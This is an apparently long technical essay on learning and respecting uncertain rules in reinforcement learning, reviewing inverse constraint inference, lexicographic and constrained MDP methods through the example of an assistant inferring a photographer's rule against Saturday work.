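A person's choices depend on both what they want and what they rule out. In a constrained MDP, the best policy behaves as if it were maximising r − λc, where r is the reward, c the constraint cost and λ a multiplier that sets how heavily the cost counts. Different combinations of r and λc can give the same difference. For example, a photographer might refuse a Saturday job with a net value of −10 points either because the job is unattractive, worth −10 with no rule, or because it is worth 100 and a rule takes off 110.

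The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example of why it matters whether a person is following a hard rule or acting on a dislike. Someone always takes a path worth 9 points instead of a shorter one worth 10. The shorter path may go through a forbidden place, or the person may dislike that place enough to subtract 2 points for it. If the longer path were worth only 7, a person with the rule would still take it, but a person with the dislike would switch to the shorter path, which is worth 8 after the deduction.

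The two explanations would predict different choices only when a wedding is good enough to outweigh the photographer's dislike. A mistake would also do the most harm then, because the assistant would either break a real rule or turn down the best job of the year for no reason.

ICRL researchers usually deal with this by assuming that the reward is known. Liu, Luo and colleagues say that the purpose is to make the constraint identifiable. With the reward fixed, a constraint is needed to explain any gap between the most rewarding behaviour and the observed behaviour. The assumption is reasonable for a robot whose task is to reach a location quickly, since an engineer wrote down the reward. It is much weaker for a private person, because nobody has written down what a free Saturday is worth to the photographer. In the worked example, the 90% figure represents the known reward. Changing it to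 99% more than halves the posterior, and the assistant can't determine from the twenty refusals which figure is right.

It sometimes helps to observe the person when the rule could not have applied. In their experiment with the volunteers, Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing the empty floor, used those walks to estimate the reward, and only then looked for the obstacle. An assistant could similarly estimate the value of fees, hours and travel from the photographer's weekday choices. That would still leave out the value of a free Saturday, since by assumption the photographer has never traded one away.

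Another approach is to infer the reward and the constraints together. According to the survey, this makes the ambiguity worse, because each is hard to identify even when the other is known. Methods that attempt it add assumptions, such as that both are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. A method by Lindner and colleagues, also described in the survey, does not require knowing the reward, because it treats only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe. An assistant that used it would be very unlikely to break a rule, but it would also refuse the photographer's first commission of any new kind.

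### Evidence from the options a person passed up

Demonstrations of compliant behaviour contain no examples of breaking a rule, so a learner has to work out what the demonstrator avoided. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do this by looking for better options that the demonstrator didn't take. They prove that if a demonstration earns the highest total reward the constraints allow, any alternative with a higher total reward must break a constraint. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have chosen that alternative and done better.

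One method learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, then simulates small changes to the demonstrator's actions, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe action. If a change would have earned more reward, the method treats it as a probable breach and trains a neural network to recognise the places such changes lead through. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method. In five more complex robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraints had between 34.6% and 96.8% fewer breaches. The earlier method also had access to 200,000 additional steps of possibly unsafe behaviour.

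Under the theorem, one refusal of an offer worth more than the day off would prove that the photographer has a rule. But the assistant would have to know that the offer was worth more, which it doesn't, and assume that the photographer never makes a poor choice. Zhang and colleagues regard their assumptions as sufficient but unlikely to hold exactly. In a separate test, they used a single demonstration to estimate the position of a boundary that a robot must not cross. The estimate was almost exactly right for one robot (−2.98, when the true value was −3). For another, whose demonstration appears to have been further from optimal, it was −2.05, which would forbid a strip of safe ground.

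In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) prove that a learner can recover constraints with straight boundaries exactly if it knows how many boundaries there are and at which points the demonstrator reached each one. It also needs at least as many independent points of this kind as the system has dimensions. A driver who never reaches the speed limit reveals little about what the limit is. Similarly, someone's refusal of a bad Saturday job doesn't show that they refused because of a rule.

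### Few observations and different motives

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, such as steering to a goal past hazards. That is not many for a learning algorithm, but it is twice as many as the photographer has provided. Their method estimates how closely a situation resembles those in the demonstrations, and lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar situations. It does not try to identify the constraints.

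The method reduced the cost of breaches by 30% to 92% compared with learning that ignored safety, but the human demonstrators had no breaches. Task performance also suffered. In a button-pressing task, for example, the humans scored 14.11 on average and the method scored −3.81.

Two older methods that infer constraints explicitly had worse problems. In the navigation task, their average breach costs were about 63, compared with 49 for the learner that ignored safety. In the button task, one of them reduced breaches more than the new method did, but its score fell to −14.12. In another task, with simple boundaries, it had the fewest breaches and about the same score as the new method. So inferring a constraint can work well in one task, but in another it can make behaviour less safe than ignoring the constraint, or so cautious that the task doesn't get done.

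A person's behaviour is easier to interpret when they have had different motives for doing the same forbidden thing. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, apply this idea to groups. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a small grid. One kind liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. Their method sorts unlabelled journeys into groups, estimates what each group likes, and treats a place as forbidden only if that makes the whole set of journeys more likely. If travellers who want different things all avoid the water, a shared constraint is a better explanation than a shared dislike.

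On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. However, modelling two kinds of traveller explains little of this gain. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with one set of preferences for all travellers, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two sets, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The method also classified harmless squares as forbidden if no traveller had visited them, more often when it had fewer journeys to learn from.

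An assistant should consider how varied the photographer's refused offers are, as well as how many there are, because offers can appeal to one person for different reasons. Twenty refusals of similar weddings might reflect a dislike of weddings. Refusing a lucrative advertisement, a prestigious portrait and a short job next door would be better evidence of a rule about Saturdays, because a single dislike would be less likely to explain all three.

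### Constraints that depend on the circumstances

One reason to infer a rule instead of copying behaviour is that the rule should still apply when circumstances change. In the survey's example of the two paths, the forbidden place stays forbidden even if the rewards change. But *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint learning finds the states from which failure is inevitable (a "backward reachable tube" in control engineering), not just those in which failure has already happened (the "failure set"). The tube carries over to new circumstances less well than a rule like the one in the example.

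A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall five metres away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Careful drivers never get into that situation, so a learner that observes them will mark it as forbidden. Whether a crash can still be avoided depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from one car could be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lax for one with worse. Qadri and colleagues point out that the failure set, which here contains only the crashes themselves, does not depend in this way on the system that produced the data.

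A photographer who has a rule against working on Saturdays might refuse Friday weddings when the client wants the pictures the next day, because the editing would take up Saturday. An assistant could easily mistake this for a rule against next-day delivery. If the photographer then hired an editor, the refusals would no longer make sense, although the rule about Saturdays would not have changed. The assistant would do better to store the rule against Saturday work separately from how long editing takes. It could then work out which Friday jobs to refuse, and update the answer when circumstances change. This requires a reasonably good model of the photographer's work, which the assistant can't get from the refusals alone.

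### Violation probabilities on the menu

The assistant still has to choose despite these difficulties. The table gives each option's probability of violating the rule, first with the posterior of 0.78 and then with the posterior of 0.34 that would apply if the past offers were poor.

| Option | Chance of Saturday work | Violation probability if the rule has probability 0.78 | Violation probability if the rule has probability 0.34 |
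|---|---|---|---|
| A: Saturday wedding | 1 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| B: Friday job | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| C: weekday job | 0.001 | 0.00078 | 0.00034 |
| D: no job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The options are in the same order in both columns, as they would be for any posterior above zero. An assistant that only wants the option least likely to break the rule therefore doesn't need to know how likely the rule is. It does need the posterior to compare the risk with a fixed limit or with the value of the job. With a limit of 0.02, for example, the Friday job would be acceptable if the past offers were poor, but not if they were tempting enough to give the rule a probability of 0.78.

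## Lexicographic optimisation

One way to use violation probabilities is to rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Each option x has a list of scores r₁(x), r₂(x) and so on, with the most important first. Option x beats option y if rᵢ(x) > rᵢ(y) at some position i and the two have equal scores at every earlier position. In an example from *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), a paper on learning with ranked objectives, scores of [5, 5, 2] beat [5, 4, 8] because the first scores are equal and the second score is higher. The third scores don't affect the result, despite the large difference between them.

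For the photographer, the first score is the negative of the probability of a violation, and the second is utility. Suppose the rule is certain and jobs never move or run over. Then only the wedding breaks the rule, so the assistant takes the Friday job, which has the highest utility of the remaining three. No wedding fee could change this choice, and nobody has to put a number on how bad Saturday work would be.

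### Nested sets of policies

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the same idea for MDPs. They start with the set Π₀ of all policies and shrink it once for each objective, in order of importance:

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

Here Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of reward i under policy π, and the maximum is over the policies π′ in Πᵢ₋₁. The slack εᵢ is how far below that maximum a policy can fall and still be considered for the lower objectives. With no slack, each round keeps only the best of the remaining policies. A policy removed for a more important objective is never restored for a less important one. Newer methods such as *LPPG-RL* (2025) also require each higher objective to stay within a set distance of its optimum.

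This definition always leaves at least one option. For example, if the photographer has promised an agency to take some job, a risk limit of zero rules out every job, but a lexicographic assistant takes the weekday job because it has the lowest risk. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer lexicographic methods when nobody knows in advance how much safety is achievable.

One of their algorithms estimates the value of each action on each objective. It keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective, then applies the same test to the remaining actions on the second, and so on. They prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. Engineers generally can't know that difference beforehand. For larger tolerances, the guarantee is only that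 the long-run loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). With a discount γ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per step allows a total loss of up to 0.1, so a tolerance that seems negligible for one booking may be too large over a hundred.

Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic algorithms with three designed to handle constraints. On a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent sometimes moved off course at random, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. Two others earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the other algorithms.

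In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic algorithms still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. This behaviour is acceptable if the first objective is merely important, but if an assistant can't work out how to keep a hard rule, the person would presumably want it to stop rather than pursue the next objective.

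### Why one score may not be enough

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, note that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous attributes. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a function u did represent the order, and that the chance p of Saturday work could be any number from 0 to 1.
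2. For each p, a job paying €200 beats a job paying €100, so u gives them different values, with a gap in between.
3. Any job with a lower p beats both of these, whatever it pays, so the gaps for different values of p never overlap.
4. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one. But fractions can be numbered one by one, and the values of p can't, so there are too few fractions and u can't exist.

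The problem disappears when the attributes have a limited number of levels, as Kohli and Jedidi showed for weighted sums. If the photographer's rule is certain, the lexicographic order of the menu is D, C, B, A. Utility minus W times the chance of Saturday work gives the same order for any W above 40,000, because W times a risk of 0.001 must exceed the weekday job's 40 points. A similar job with a risk of 0.0001 would require a W above 400,000.

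No single weight works for every possible menu. But an assistant could use one weight throughout if it rounded risks to four decimal places and no job were worth more than some fixed maximum. The impossibility proof is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds.

### Thresholds and plans with several steps

A slack limits how far an option may fall below the best, whereas a threshold sets a score that counts as good enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a traveller, who could ask for a journey that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest route or one that takes at most 30 minutes. In the thresholded order, every score vᵢ except the last becomes min(vᵢ, τᵢ), where τᵢ is the threshold. Options that score at or above the threshold therefore tie on that objective and are compared on the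 next.

Thresholds cause trouble when a plan has several steps. Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. This assumes that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what happened earlier. With a threshold on a total, it can. Suppose that the photographer accepts a total risk of 0.05 per month. In the last week, a Friday job with that risk is fine if the assistant has taken no other risks, but not if it has already accepted a similar job. A state that records only the current offers doesn't distinguish the two cases. The assistant could add the missing history to the state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this for the highest cost incurred so far,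 though it means planning for many more states.

An older algorithm, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, applies a version of the Bellman equation anyway. Tercan and Prabhu show how it fails in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal square, which is the only source of reward for that objective, and its second is to avoid bad squares. If the agent discounts later rewards, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold. Every earlier step falls short, so the agent heads for the goal without trying to avoid the bad squares. Without discounting, every step meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards, so it has no reason ever to go there.

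Replacing the threshold with a slack, as Li and Czarnecki (2018) did in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, does not solve the problem in this maze. Tercan and Prabhu add that an earlier slack-based method is proven to converge, but only for slacks that are generally too tight to express what users want.

Their own method adjusts the policy directly, without the Bellman equation. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each adjustment to protect more important objectives. In a maze of the kind that defeated the older algorithm, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When avoiding bad squares was the first objective, 7 of 10 did. These results are better than the older algorithm's, but the method is still unreliable. The photographer's menu involves only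 one step, so these faults don't arise there, but an assistant planning a whole wedding season would have to deal with them.

### Two systems that put rules first

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains an agent to estimate rule violations and reward separately. The agent keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these. In one example, a taxi in a 50 km/h zone can stop illegally for a customer (100 points), or drive on to a nearby parking spot at 70 km/h (80 points), 50 km/h (60 points) or 30 km/h (40 points). The illegal stop and the 70 km/h option each break a rule, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h, which earns more than 30 km/h. In a simulated town, the trained taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a rule. In a second version of the town, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points.

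Alcaraz accepts that this selection may be too strict and offers a version with a tolerance. Suppose three actions earn 10, 15 and 20 points, with 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations respectively. The strict agent picks the action that earns 10 points, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 picks the one that earns 15. In another simulated town, an agent with a tolerance of one violation earned more than the strict agent by cutting across a pavement that the strict agent did not cross.

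A small tolerance also has a technical use, which is to allow for error in the learned values. A difference between 0.999 and 0.998 may only mean that training hasn't finished, but a strict agent would still choose between actions based on it. This justifies a tolerance about as large as the error in the estimates, but not one large enough to permit a real and known risk, such as the Friday job's.

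*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on recorded data, so the agent never has to try anything dangerous during training. Each round of training first reduces the expected safety cost and then increases reward. The second phase includes a penalty that grows while the cost is above a fixed limit. The table compares the results with those of two earlier methods, LSPC-O and FISOR, on 12 simulated robot tasks. A cost below 1 is within the limit.

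| Method | Reward, 5 speed-limit tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 running and circling tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe stayed within the cost limit on all 12 tasks and had the highest average reward. Yang and colleagues treat any cost below the limit as equally safe, so LexiSafe ranks first. Without the limit, a strict lexicographic comparison would put FISOR first because its costs are the lowest, and LexiSafe last because its costs are the highest.

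Yang and colleagues also tested a version of LexiSafe for several ranked costs in a driving simulator. It satisfied both safety limits when they ranked crashes before speeding and speeding before reward. A weighted sum did not produce a satisfactory policy with a crash weight of 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. This suggests that a priority order can be easier to train with than a set of weights. However, LexiSafe could adjust its penalties during training, whereas each weighted sum kept its initial weights.

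### When the rule is only probable

Alcaraz and Yang et al. both work with rules or costs that somebody has specified. The photographer's assistant has only a posterior probability of 0.78 that a rule exists. The natural adaptation is to minimise the probability of a violation first and maximise utility second.

Without slack, the assistant chooses D (no job), giving up 40 points to avoid a violation probability of 0.00078. It would make the same choice if the posterior were one in a million, or if it had to give up 40,000 points. Two risky options almost never have exactly the same violation probability, so utility almost never affects the choice, except between options with no risk.

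Adding slack allows any of the four choices:

| Slack in violation probability | Options that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D: no job |
| 0.001 | C, D | C: weekday job |
| 0.05 | B, C, D | B: Friday job |
| 0.8 | A, B, C, D | A: Saturday wedding |

The order of priority, the posterior and the utilities are the same in every row. Only the slack changes, so it alone determines the trade-off between the photographer's possible rule and everything else. On this menu it works just like a budget for violation probability, since D has no risk. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of work, a decision that a lexicographic order seemed to avoid.

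A slack is also a crude answer to that question. With a slack of 0.05, the assistant ignores any risk below the limit and rejects any option above it, whatever the reward. If a second Friday job were worth 59 points and could not run into Saturday, the assistant would still take the original one, accepting a violation probability of 0.039 for one extra point. Yet it would turn down a job worth 10,000 points with a violation probability of 0.051. Few people would agree with the first choice, whatever they thought of the second.

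The choice can also depend on offers that the assistant would never accept. Alcaraz suggests that the tolerance could be a percentage of the range between the best and worst options. On the photographer's menu, 10% of the range is 0.078, so the assistant takes the Friday job. If the couple cancelled the wedding, the range would shrink to 0.039 and the tolerance to 0.0039, and the assistant would switch to the weekday job even though neither job had changed.

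A fixed slack avoids this problem, but the risk limit it sets still depends on the safest option available. With a slack of 0.0385, the assistant takes the weekday job from the full menu. If declining all work were impossible, it would take the Friday job, because the slack would be added to the weekday job's risk.

### Giving priority only to well-established rules

A defender of the lexicographic approach could reply that the assistant should give a rule priority only if its posterior probability is above some cutoff, and otherwise ignore it. This is partly right, because an assistant can imagine any number of rules, including one against turning down regular clients, which choosing D might break. If every conceivable rule had priority over utility, the assistant would choose by comparing minute probabilities and would never consider the photographer's income.

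But with a cutoff, a small change in the evidence can abruptly change what the assistant does. Suppose the cutoff is 0.75. Under the assumptions that gave 0.78, the posterior is 0.74 after 18 refusals and 0.76 after 19. After 18, the assistant ignores the rule and takes the wedding, the riskiest option, despite a 74% chance that this is something the photographer would never accept. After one more refusal, it treats the rule as certain and chooses the safest option, which is to take no work at all, not even the weekday job.

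The second half of the jump also shows that the cutoff deals with only one kind of uncertainty. It determines whether the assistant should act as if the rule exists, but not how much risk of breaking it is acceptable. Setting the acceptable risk would also require a slack, so there would be two numbers to choose.

Choosing the cutoff is itself a trade-off. A low cutoff makes the photographer lose good jobs to rules that don't exist, while a high one lets the assistant break rules that do. Anyone choosing between 0.75 and 0.95 has to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one broken rule. That comparison is made when the assistant is designed instead of at each booking, which has some practical value because the photographer could approve a cutoff once rather than judge every job. The jump at the cutoff could be smaller if the assistant gave weak evidence some weight below it, but the assistant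 would then be using a weighted trade-off for every uncertain rule.

### Learning the order and its tolerance from choices

One can also infer the slack from the person's own behaviour. Hüyük and colleagues' method, LORI, infers several reward functions, their order of importance, and how large a difference in each must be before it matters. It uses pairs of options and a record of which one the decision-maker preferred.

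For objective i, the probability that option x seems significantly better than option y is

P(x ≻ᵢ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

The tolerance εᵢ is the difference at which this probability reaches one half. The consistency parameter αᵢ controls how predictable the choices are: with a high value, differences clearly above the tolerance almost always decide. If neither option seems significantly better, they count as equivalent on that objective (x ≡ᵢ y). The probability of choosing x over y is then

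P(x ≻ y) = Σᵢ P(x ≻ᵢ y) × Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ P(x ≡ⱼ y)

where Π stands for a product. Each objective decides only in the cases where all the more important ones have found no significant difference.

This leaves room for exceptions. Suppose the photographer's first objective scores 1 for a free Saturday and 0 for a working one, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a consistency of 10. The photographer would then refuse a tempting Saturday job about 99.3% of the time. Accepting one is unlikely here, rather than impossible as it would be under Scobee and Sastry's model for someone with the rule, so a single exception would not rule out a strong priority for free Saturdays.

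Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a threshold of five, and their second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences. A method that inferred a single reward function from the same comparisons predicted 89.1%, and another that learned from the clinicians' actions predicted 88.1%. Under the simulated preferences, the treatment policy trained with LORI beat the clinicians' policy 71.5% of the time, compared with about 66% for the two alternatives and 75.1% for the best possible policy. But the simulation generated its preferences from a lexicographic model, which favoured LORI. When a single reward function generated them instead, LORI still did best, but by a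 smaller margin.

Their other example used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019, covering 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million comparisons. Need was how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit was how much longer the patient would live with one. The single reward function made one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. LORI put need first and found a tolerance equivalent to about 64 days. Benefit could decide between patients whose needs differed by less than that, but Hüyük and colleagues report that no benefit could outweigh a difference of more than 65 days. This fits American practice, in which the sickest patients are offered livers first and doctors may decline an offer and wait for a better match.

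Even so, "no benefit" may be too strong. LORI's first reward function also gave benefit a very small weight. Taken literally, that weight means about 14 extra years of life would bring a 100-day difference in need back within the tolerance. As with the computer buyers, the data show that the rate of exchange is very high, but not that it is infinite.

The liver example shows that a slack can come from behaviour instead of an engineer's guess. But the behaviour has to include choices on both sides of the tolerance. The photographer's twenty refusals were all of work that was certain to fall on a Saturday, so if the photographer does put Saturdays first, any slack below 1 fits them equally well. That range includes slacks that would lead the assistant to choose the Friday job, the weekday job or no job at all. Choices about Friday jobs could narrow the range. If the photographer regularly accepted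 a 5% risk of running into Saturday but refused a 20% risk, the tolerance would probably lie between the two.

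## Constrained Markov decision processes

A lexicographic slack limits risk relative to the safest available option. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets the limit directly, as a budget for expected total cost, and the assistant maximises expected reward within it. When the rule is only probable, the photographer's assistant can use violation probabilities as costs. With a budget of 0.05, the Friday job fits (0.039) and the Saturday wedding is far over (0.78). The best policy for the problem as posed still takes the wedding about 1.5% of the time and the Friday job the other 98.5%.

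### Occupancy measures

Solving a CMDP by adjusting the policy directly is awkward because probabilities at different steps multiply. Suppose the assistant answers an enquiry with probability p and, if the client then asks for a Saturday, agrees with probability q. The chance of a Saturday booking is proportional to pq, so it isn't linear in p and q. If the assistant instead chooses p and x = pq, the chance is proportional to x, and the only new requirement is that x can't exceed p.

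An occupancy measure does the same for a whole MDP. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, define it as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Expected reward is proportional to the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, and expected cost to the sum of c(s, a)ρ(s, a). Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that both are linear in ρ, though not in the policy. The shares also can't be negative, and the time spent in each state has to match the chance of starting there plus the flow into it. These conditions are linear too, so the whole problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state turns the solution back into a policy,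 as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out.

The photographer's menu has one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each option:

maximise 100x_A + 60x_B + 40x_C

subject to 0.78x_A + 0.039x_B + 0.00078x_C ≤ 0.05

where the four probabilities, including x_D, add up to 1. Always taking the Friday job leaves 0.011 of the budget unused. Moving one percentage point of probability from the Friday job to the wedding adds 0.4 points of expected utility and uses 0.0074 of the budget. The assistant can therefore move about 1.5 percentage points before the budget runs out, which raises expected utility from 60 to 60.6.

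### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to solve large CMDPs is to replace the budget with a charge. For a budget B and a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − B)

where V is the policy's expected reward and C its expected cost. For any fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The maximum is never below the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget pays no net charge. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible.

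Paternain and colleagues prove that the lowest bound equals the true optimum, so there is no duality gap, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. The proof relies on the fact that the average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. The best reward under the average of two budgets is therefore at least the average of the best rewards under each, and this concavity closes the gap.

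For the photographer's menu with a budget of 0.05, the multiplier λ is about 54. The wedding then scores 100 − 54 × 0.78 = 57.9 and the Friday job 60 − 54 × 0.039 = 57.9, so the assistant is indifferent between them. λ is also the rate at which expected utility would rise with a larger budget.

| Budget | Best policy | Expected utility | Best single option | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 64% C, 36% D | 25.6 | D (0 points) | 51,282 |
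| 0.01 | 24% B, 76% C | 44.8 | C (40 points) | 523 |
| 0.05 | 1.5% A, 98.5% B | 60.6 | B (60 points) | 54 |

A budget therefore implies an exchange rate between risk and utility, even though nobody has stated one. The rate also depends on which options are available, so the same budget could imply a quite different rate next week.

Engineers rarely know λ in advance. They start with a guess and update it after each round:

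λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − budget))

where η is a step size. If λ starts at zero, the photographer's assistant takes the wedding, which is 0.73 over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 54, the assistant switches to the Friday job, which is 0.011 under budget, so λ slowly falls until the wedding looks better again. In the long run there are about 66 Friday jobs for each wedding, which is the same 1.5%.

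No fixed λ would reliably produce this mixture. At λ = 54 the two jobs tie, so an assistant that always took the wedding would also maximise the Lagrangian. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that the problem arises in ordinary tasks. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so. They therefore treat λ as part of the state and keep updating it after training. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet the requirements and that its reward is close to the best possible.

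This would replace the photographer's coin toss with a schedule. After enough Friday jobs, the assistant would have enough unused budget to take a wedding, and would take one. The choice would be predictable, but the photographer probably wouldn't mind it any less.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how adjusting the multiplier λ can also cause a lag during training, in which policies are unsafe while λ is too small and over-cautious once it has grown too large. Their method adds a correction whenever the policy is over budget, and makes it stronger where changing the policy has little effect on the cost. They report a faster return to safety on simulated navigation and movement tasks.

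### The objection to randomising

Solving a CMDP with one budget never requires mixing more than two deterministic policies. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves more generally that the number of policies needed is at most one more than the number of independent limits the optimal solution reaches.

If the assistant took the wedding, the photographer would presumably ask why, and the only honest answer would be that it had chosen at random. Nothing distinguishes this wedding from the ones the same policy would have declined, and the assistant thought there was a 78% chance that the photographer would never accept it. McMahan (2024) makes a similar objection in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, with the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes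 lanes or runs out of fuel.

I think most people would complain about randomising, even though the Friday job is risky too and randomising raises the overall violation probability only from 3.9% to 5%, which is within the chosen limit. A photographer who cared only about that overall figure would have no reason to complain. This suggests that people also care whether the assistant knowingly chose an option that would probably break the rule, which the budget doesn't take into account.

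Forbidding the assistant to randomise loses points, because a single option usually leaves part of the budget unused. The loss is only 0.6 points with a budget of 0.05, but 4.8 points with a budget of 0.01. With a budget of 0.0005, all the points are lost, because the only single option that fits is no job.

Finding the best policy can also take a lot of computation. With four options, the assistant can check each one. Over many steps, choosing whole actions to fit a budget is like packing a bag with items that can't be cut up. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. McMahan's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best value in a reasonable time. It works backwards from a given reward to find the way of reaching it that uses the least of the budget, so it can round the rewards to save time without exceeding the budget.

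### Limits on the average, the chance and the worst case

A budget for expected cost is only one way to limit breaches. Suppose we are certain that the photographer has the rule, and the photographer receives two offers. A tour has a 1% chance of taking up ten Saturdays, and a studio job has a 10% chance of taking up one. Each has an expected cost of 0.1 Saturdays.

| Type of limit | Example | Tour | Studio job |
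|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | At most 0.1 Saturdays on average | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chance of a breach | At most a 5% chance of any Saturday work | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Worst case | No Saturday work in any possible outcome | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The limit on expected cost does not distinguish between the offers, and the limit on the chance of a breach does not account for how many Saturdays the tour could take. Only the worst-case limit is hard in the everyday sense. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues consider hard constraints inadequate in uncertain environments because a policy can rarely reduce the probability of a breach to zero.

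Worst-case limits remove the reason to randomise. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits on total cost that must hold at every moment, and proves that some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one. Every action that a randomised policy might pick has to respect the limit, so the assistant can just take the best of those actions.

Limits on the chance of a breach are harder to plan for. Whether another risk is acceptable depends on what has already happened, so *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets policies depend on a record of the past as well as the current state. McMahan notes that even approximate solutions are provably hard to compute under such limits.

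### Policies that fail on purpose

A limit on the chance of failure can also make deliberate failure optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A controller can do nothing, which has no cost and always fails, or try, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If it must succeed at least 25% of the time, the policy with the lowest average cost is to toss a coin to decide whether to try. Always trying would succeed twice as often, but at a higher average cost.

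Schmid and colleagues argue that the cost of a failed attempt is often irrelevant, as with the fuel used by an aeroplane that crashes, so their method minimises cost over successful runs only. It can also leave out the highest-cost successful runs, because otherwise the controller could lower the measured cost by turning a high-cost success into a failure. They show that the problem is still a CMDP if the state includes the cost so far.

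They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target past obstacles with a probability of 60%. The table shows average costs over 1,000 runs.

| Obstacle course | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: new | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
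| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

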